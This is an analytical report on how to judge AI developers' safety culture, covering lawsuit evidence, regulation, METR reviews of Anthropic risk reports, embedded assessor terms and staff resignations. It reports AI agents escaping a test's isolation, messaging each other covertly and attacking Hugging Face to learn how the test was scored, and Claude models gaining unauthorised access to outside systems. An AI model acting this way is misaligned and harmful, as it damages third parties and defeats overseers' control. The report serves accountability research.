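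On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury had to decide what Musk should have known and by when. The deadlines fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as proof of its reading of the diaries and emails.

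Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The appeal that International Business Times reported as under way that summer is in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Each side's lawyers then choose which to present, and the judge decides what the jury may see. Musk's lawyers had reason to choose passages in which OpenAI's leaders seemed greedy, and OpenAI's lawyers had reason to choose ones in which Musk seemed to want control. Having both sides select is better than having only one do it, because each can expose what the other leaves out. But neither has much reason to present the record of a routine meeting at which people discussed a safety test and agreed to wait for the result.

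Much of the evidence concerned personal conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a 2017 plan for a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority. He would have appointed four members of a 12-person board, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have appointed or taken one seat each. These negotiations are good evidence of how the founders bargained over power, but they reveal little about the habits of the much larger company OpenAI later became.

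Brockman's diaries are good evidence of what he was thinking, because he presumably did not write them for a jury. They are weaker evidence of OpenAI's culture, unless messages from people who were not his allies show the same assumptions.

The trial also revealed more about the board's removal of Altman in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His removal is more closely related to safety culture, because a board can only oversee safety if the chief executive gives it accurate information. However, the directors and executives involved had taken sides, so their complaints and defences need the same checks as any other interested person's report. An investigator could look for a specific decision that the board had asked about, and compare what Altman told the directors with what his staff had told him.

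The lawsuit was about a charity's money and when Musk should have discovered its plans, so lawyers had limited reason to look for records of how managers weighed safety tests against release dates. Readers also have no comparable diaries and private messages from inside OpenAI's competitors, so they cannot tell whether the rivalry among OpenAI's founders was unusual or whether a lawsuit would have uncovered much the same at any fast-growing AI company.

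## What AI developers' own reports show

The lawsuit over OpenAI revealed some of its private messages, but the court was deciding a dispute about a charity. Outsiders who want to judge an AI developer's safety culture have to rely mainly on what the company writes about itself, along with a few outside reviews and the accounts of people who have left. However long and technical a document is, it is weak evidence of care if a careless company would have written much the same thing.

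### What the law asks developers to record

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

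| Record | SB 53, as signed | EU code, as published |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Developers must publish a similar report when they release a model | Developers send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office |
| Risk report | Large developers must send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally | The model report must explain why the risks are acceptable |
| Incident report | Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office |
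| Staff survey | No duty | Anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns count as a good sign |
| Internal concern channel | Large developers must let staff raise concerns anonymously | Active use of the channel counts as a good sign |

The last two entries for the EU come from a part of the code under which companies should promote a "healthy risk culture". Other signs of such a culture listed there include leaders who explain the safety rules to staff, staff who can challenge decisions, and risk assessors independent enough to give unwelcome answers. Companies can easily claim most of these. A company that knows good survey results will count in its favour also has a reason to word the questions gently.

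Once the law requires every large developer to publish a report when it releases a model, careful and careless companies will both do so, and readers will learn little from the fact that a report exists. Anything a company adds voluntarily becomes more informative. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes specific claims somewhat more believable but gives lawyers a reason to remove them.

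Companies can write one document for the regulator and another for everyone else. Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of something like this in an exchange with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin said Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" was weaker than its voluntary safety policy and did not bind it at all on models used inside the company. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

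The duties themselves may change. Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In one section of a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic staff argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. They feared that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up the creation of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work alone had become too easy to be useful, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

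METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, and Anthropic gave it the survey questions privately. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

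That answer is too broad to support the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. The results would have looked the same whether every respondent thought the chance was 1% or 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording might lead people to understate what the model could do, though it considered this a minor problem. Anthropic titled the survey after the capability threshold it was trying to rule out, and told respondents that their answers would be a main input to its decision about that threshold. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's own experiments had also made it doubt that employees could accurately judge the effect of AI on their work.

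Five of the 16 respondents did not at first choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and later wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody followed up in the same way with the other 11. If any of them had also misread the question, but in a way that made their answers more reassuring, those answers would have stood. A procedure like this can only lower the number of worrying answers. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

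Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one participant had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

A careless company could easily have written the sentence about "none of the participants". It would have been less likely to disclose the five initial dissenters, as METR notes Anthropic did in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, or to give the questions to a reviewer who might criticise them. The survey is therefore some evidence that Anthropic was open with outsiders, but also that it accepted a weak measurement when the result was reassuring.

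METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic concluded in February that the risk was very low, before most of the model's months of public use. Its staff had more evidence than they published, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how employees used it. METR found this evidence helpful but not enough without outside evidence. A company can reach a correct conclusion with a low standard of proof, so its standard of proof is a better guide to how it makes decisions than whether its conclusion was correct.

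### Corrections and the versions readers see

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions. One reviewed the risk report as it stood, and the other allowed for two corrections that METR expected. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements.

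METR published both versions of its review on 8 May. It deleted its criticism of the two points from the second version, where it wrote that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. That version's list of current problems omits the miscount, though an appendix explains the change. METR recommended that readers refer to the original review, which covers the report as METR received it.

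Criticism had also disappeared during an earlier review. In October 2025 METR examined Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a previous version of the review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report, so the number of remaining issues reflects both the quality of its first draft and how well it responded to criticism.

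METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the documents behind it. This was one of its requests for further detail, some of which Anthropic answered in writing and some in calls. The question is unusual in a technical review, but useful because a report can be accurate on every point it covers and still leave out something that staff elsewhere in the company know about.

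### The August report and the moving threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It listed ways its analysis might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes, and included a critique of the report by Claude. Claude is Anthropic's own product and so not an independent reviewer, but its critique disclosed an internal disagreement, which company documents usually omit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude wrote that a decision to raise a risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

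A careless company would probably have published the final rating without mentioning the argument. Admitting that there was one resembles recording a dissent in committee minutes that normally show only agreement. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the company chose caution or convenience without knowing what each side argued and what the losing side wanted the company to do.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could check whether the reasoning was coherent, but had no new evidence to check the facts against. METR's review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, used far more internal data.

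The second review depended on a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

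METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a longer study published the same day, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

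This supports an objection METR raised in the spring. Anthropic had argued in February that its models could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research while humans still set the overall direction, and that this could also be dangerous. By its account, something close to that was happening at Anthropic by the autumn.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was wrong in August. The threshold is twofold acceleration, and METR's range includes values well below and well above two, so careful analysts could reach different answers. But an early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt action while the evidence is still uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not speaking for the review, drew a stronger conclusion. thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as writing that the threshold "has already been crossed".

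Anthropic had also changed this threshold in the August report. It may have had good reasons, since it found the abilities covered by the old threshold hard to measure. A reader should still apply both definitions to the same data, because a company that revises a limit and reports that it is within that limit in the same document has made two judgements, and either could be too generous.

METR's longer study again cited staff opinion, this time as evidence of danger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, their estimates with Mythos 5 had been half as high.

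A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model goes on waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so employees may have overestimated their own gains. METR's stronger evidence was a record of test scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. Since October 2025, these scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate doesn't rely on staff opinions, though it depends on an index that Anthropic designed.

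Outsiders could check only part of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

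### Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published the findings of their investigation into the agents' behaviour.

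The timeline in OpenAI's account reveals more about the company than any other part. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI determined only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible. This is a damaging admission, and a careless company might have begun its account with how quickly it contained the agents once it knew.

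METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

These findings explain the agents' behaviour better than the staff's. To judge OpenAI's safety culture, an investigator would want to know who approved the test, who was supposed to be watching it, whether anyone had warned that the isolation might fail, and why a week passed before the company traced the attack to itself. An account that concentrates on the agents could draw attention away from the people who set them running. The first official account of Chernobyl similarly drew attention away from the reactor's designers by concentrating on the operators.

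The two accounts are also less independent than they seem. METR and Redwood presumably relied on logs that OpenAI had kept, so their agreement with OpenAI on basic facts confirms that both read the logs the same way, but not that the logs were complete. Hugging Face's disclosure is a better check on the dates because it came from an organisation with different records and interests.

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI when the attack happened, explained the staff's part in it by calling such incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Financial Express. If he is right, the attack shows a habit that several companies share, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI in particular.

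Two exercises give some support to his view. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In March a METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic and found several there too.

### Anthropic's fourth incident

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking security tests in what they had been told was a simulation, but a mistake in the test environment had connected them to the internet.

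Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) admits that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to send to METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

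A careless company could have stopped at three cases, and few outsiders would have known. Anthropic found the fourth only because it was preparing files for a reviewer, so a review can improve a company's records before the reviewer reads any of them.

The larger search may have missed incidents beyond the four already known. Its first stage filtered out about 98% of the transcripts, so Claude would never have seen an incident that lacked the signs used for filtering. The search did find all four known incidents again, which suggests that it works on similar ones. However, the same outside partner had built all four tests, so this result is little evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident.

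Anthropic described the cause of the incidents differently to different readers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to the company's own security practices and to two faults in the models, which had rationalised harmful actions and been willing to take them to finish a narrow task. According to Calvin, Anthropic had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better, according to Mowshowitz's summary.

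The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a model could behave badly in pursuit of a test score without having a hostile goal. But the letter's emphasis suited a company that did not want legislators to doubt its models. An investigator with only the letter would have looked for a technical slip, while the public post raises questions about how Anthropic trains its models and why its security failed.

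### The resignation of David Robinson

On 3 October 2026 the Atlantic published Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had led the drafting of its current rules for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew firsthand how OpenAI wrote these documents.

The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* summarises Robinson's main charge, that OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment" had become too dangerous as its systems grew more capable. Iterative deployment means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed was necessary.

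Robinson gave one piece of evidence that an auditor could check against OpenAI's staff records. In extracts that thezvi reprints, he says that as far as he knows he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of protecting the financial system from collapse. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

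Mowshowitz writes that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google do not hire such experts either. So even if the claim about OpenAI is true, it is more useful for comparing AI companies with nuclear operators than with one another.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A careless company could also have made the first claim, but the second refers to decisions, and OpenAI could point to some. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved a planned model after internal safety tests. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack, which fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI waits for problems. The shelved model fits it less well,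 because the public never had access to it.

Some of Robinson's former colleagues responded in more detail. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", although he presented the problem as new and caused by more capable models. His agreement carries particular weight because he was publicly siding with a critic of his own employer. Another employee, who posts under the name roon, defended iterative deployment as a "massive success". Miles Brundage, who once helped promote the idea, thought learning from real use was sensible but regretted that the term had given people "license to sloppiness".

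People who leave an organisation in protest have reasons to describe it harshly. They may need to justify leaving to their friends or themselves, or may have quarrelled with a manager. Those who leave contentedly seldom publish essays about it. Robinson's record makes some of these motives less likely in his case. Achiam remembered him as sober and not ideological, and Mowshowitz notes that he was not very worried about human extinction, so he did not arrive with the most common reason for condemning AI companies.

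The number of departures is also informative, but less than it seems. In an invented example, a company has 100 safety staff. Five of them think its culture is broken if it is healthy, and 50 do if it is poor. Each person who thinks this has a 10% chance of resigning and saying so publicly. At least one such resignation would occur in 41% of companies with a healthy culture and more than 99% of those with a poor one, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favour of a poor culture. Five such resignations would be almost impossible with a healthy culture and quite likely with a poor one.

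That calculation assumes people decide independently, and they clearly do not. Robinson wrote that he was joining a "parade of former colleagues". Mowshowitz calls the recent resignations a preference cascade, set off by Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September. As in the model of ten potential protesters, a few people speaking up can make it easier for others to do so. A run of resignations may therefore reveal opinions that staff had held for years, so it does not show that the culture suddenly got worse.

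People who stay are biased too, because they have salaries, shares and friendships to protect. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the week Robinson resigned may also have made others more careful about what they say, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Those who stay are also more likely than those who leave to approve of the company. If 20 of 100 employees think the culture is poor and ten of them leave, the share of critics falls from 20% to about 11%, and the next staff survey will show an improvement even if the culture hasn't changed.

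The best way to check Robinson's essay would be to search his own earlier work, the 12 safety reports, for the weaknesses he later described. If they are there, the essay adds emphasis more than information. If they are missing, he may have changed his mind, the problems may be recent, or they may have been outside the reports' scope. Mowshowitz found many problems in the last report, which covers OpenAI's model Astra. He says the report "is screaming that things are horribly wrong" to those able to understand it. That supports Robinson's sincerity, since he seems to have been recording bad news while he was still an employee.

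### Why candour can bring worse press

When a company publishes bad news about itself, journalists can quote it without investigating. The Next Web took its headline about 133 million contractor chats without bioweapon filters from Anthropic's August risk report. A competitor that also ran chats without these filters but didn't disclose it would not have drawn such a headline.

A reader who ranks companies by the number of critical articles about them may in effect be ranking them by how much they disclose. Similarly, the number of incident reports at a hospital partly measures how willing staff are to report.

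A company that keeps quiet risks being found out, so the choice depends on how likely that is and how much it would cost. If a voluntary disclosure costs the company one unit of reputation, hiding the failure is cheaper as long as:

chance of exposure × cost if exposed < 1

If the chance of exposure is 20%, a company does better by staying silent unless a scandal would hurt it more than five times as much as an admission. Laws such as SB 53 can change this incentive by adding penalties for unreported incidents. Readers can also change it by judging a company much more harshly for a failure it concealed than for one it announced.

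Bad news may also serve the company that publishes it. METR's November findings alarmed people who worry about AI, and the reports appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An investor could read the same findings as proof that the company's products were improving faster than ever. McCandlish stressed the safety implications, and nothing suggests he was insincere, but if the admission also helped sell shares, it was only partly against the company's interest.

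Amodei argues that people should judge Anthropic by what it has given up. He says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead. This is his own account of his own company, but a delay is harder to fake than a paragraph about values because competitors and customers can see when a product goes on sale. Calvin's list includes a decision that points the other way. Anthropic removed its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

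Incidents that outsiders discovered or disclosed are the fairest basis for comparing companies, because their disclosure did not depend on how candid each company was. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. There are too few such cases to rank OpenAI and Anthropic.

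## What outside assessors may see and publish

An outside assessor can check what an AI developer reports about itself, but the developer usually decides which records the assessor sees, which staff they may question and what they may publish. These terms affect how much readers can conclude from a finding. Suppose a company skipped a required safety test, and the only trace is in messages between two managers. An assessor who can search the company's messages may find it, but one who receives only models and test results will not, and can truthfully report finding no sign of a skipped test.

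In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in September that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access".

The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. One proposal under discussion would stop people embedded at one company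 from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for any one evaluator to compare the two companies.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, which had already reviewed its risk reports, was starting work with employee-like access. According to Reuters, the six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

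Outside assessors still have no access to customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information. Of these, an investigator of safety culture would most need the privileged information, because managers tend to consult lawyers about the most serious incidents.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was deleted. This can help readers judge whether the deletion protected a trade secret or hid something embarrassing.

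Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to deletions they can challenge in public.

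A favourable report from the first tier is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic keeps this power because new evaluators are still learning how its models work. They may well misread unfamiliar data. But after SecureBio's review, Anthropic will also decide whether to give it more access and more freedom to publish, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid a quarrel.

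METR is in a stronger financial position. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although companies give it free access to their models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic therefore could not bankrupt METR by ending the arrangement, but it could stop METR from doing the work its donors pay for.

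Six people also have limited time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that employee-level access brings "employee-level volume". A team also designing its own tests will leave many documents unread. Its report will be easier to interpret if it states which records the team searched, how it searched them, and what it found.

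### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research organisations and gave each a different task. The table draws on the terms that thezvi reprints and summarises.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
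| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main readers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

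The assessors receive technical material that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

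Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI control so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic, but the published terms support much of its argument. OpenAI stated in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

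For a study of safety culture, the assessors' tasks matter even more than the limits on their access. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They could all do their work well and still not learn what managers do when a test threatens to delay a launch. A follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce hope to begin in early 2027 would come closest to showing this, because Transluce would receive information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

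Apollo's agreement is the best documented of the four, and it differs from METR's at Anthropic on several points.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may speak to |
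| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model design | Information that OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can challenge publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reporting what staff say | Subject to the same exclusions and redactions | Only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

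OpenAI had imposed stricter terms that summer, when one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone accompanied both researchers on site and that their computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, whereas Apollo can at least explain how deletions affect its conclusions.

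OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among seven principles the company published in September. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, because attackers could use the details, but less sense for a finding about culture. If managers routinely overrule testers, the company is unlikely to change this in a few weeks, and an early report would not help an attacker.

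### What Apollo may report from conversations

Under the last rule in the table, Apollo may publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The general protocols in OpenAI's announcement include a heading on employee discussions and attestation, so other assessors may face a similar rule.

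The rule does little harm to technical findings. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. But if she says that nobody on her team would dare to delay a launch, no log will show this, and OpenAI is unlikely to attest to it. Apollo could ask for examples of launches that someone wanted to delay, but if people were afraid to object, there may be none. The rule is therefore most likely to keep what staff say about the safety climate out of a report.

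Asking for attestation could also expose the person who spoke. OpenAI knows which employees it has approved, and a specific claim may point to one of them. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but an employee with a complaint about her manager may not want the company to know that she asked to talk to the assessors.

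There is still a good case for some check. An employee may misremember, know only part of the story or want to damage a colleague, and a company cannot easily answer an anonymous remark in a published report. Attestation can also strengthen evidence. If OpenAI confirms something damaging that an engineer said, readers have the company's own admission instead of one person's word.

A refusal to confirm a statement is harder to interpret than a confirmation. Suppose Apollo hears ten damaging statements that it cannot verify, and seven of them are true. OpenAI confirms three of the true ones and refuses to confirm the other seven statements, four of which are true. A refused statement therefore still has a 57% chance of being true, compared with 70% before the refusal. Readers would learn more if Apollo published the number and subjects of the refused statements, because a report with only the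 three confirmed ones would make the problems look rarer than they were.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no reported rule of this kind. METR can use what it hears to decide which records to read, and can publish that information unless it falls into a protected category, so METR has to judge for itself whether an employee is reliable.

### Silent exit from a joint report

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how evaluators may be unable to publish some evidence even when nobody can veto their report. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report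 for each company, asked which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote a public report that the companies had no right to approve.

Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without explanation, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. This can bias the published results. In an invented example, an assessor writes worrying drafts about 40 of 100 companies and reassuring drafts about the rest. Half of the companies with worrying drafts leave, but only one in 20 of those with reassuring drafts do.

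| | Reassuring | Worrying | Share worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Companies that leave | 3 | 20 | |
| Published results | 57 | 20 | 26% |

Every published result is accurate, but together they make the industry look safer than it is, because companies left silently and readers do not know that anything is missing. If the assessor announced that 23 companies had left, readers could work out that between 20% and 43% of the original drafts were worrying.

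Nothing suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but an outsider could not tell if one had. xAI has provided access for other METR evaluations but is not among the pilot's four participants. Its absence alone does not show whether METR invited it, or whether it refused or left.

A company's option to leave can also affect the report if it stays, because an evaluator who presses too hard may lose a participant. METR acknowledged that needing good relationships with the companies affected how it designed the pilot and which deletions it contested. It set a relatively high bar for objecting, and usually mentioned a deletion only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some "interesting pieces of color" were removed without being mentioned. Such details could be the most useful part of the report for a historian or a culture auditor, because an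 anecdote that adds nothing to an estimate of risk may still show how staff treat a warning.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider particularly relevant. This is reasonable editing, but it biases the report in the companies' favour if equally weak flattering claims stay in. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, which makes the report less useful for judging which has the best safety culture.

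METR stands by its conclusions, and it had good reasons for accepting these terms. The companies were giving evaluators more direct access and more editorial independence than before, and some might have refused to join without an option to withdraw. METR admitted, against its own interest, that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and called for clearer standards on disclosure.

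Similar pressures affected METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. Reuters reports that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, although they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted weighing the risk that a harsh report would deter companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

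### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in that investigation, reportedly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi calls this the ostensible reason and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

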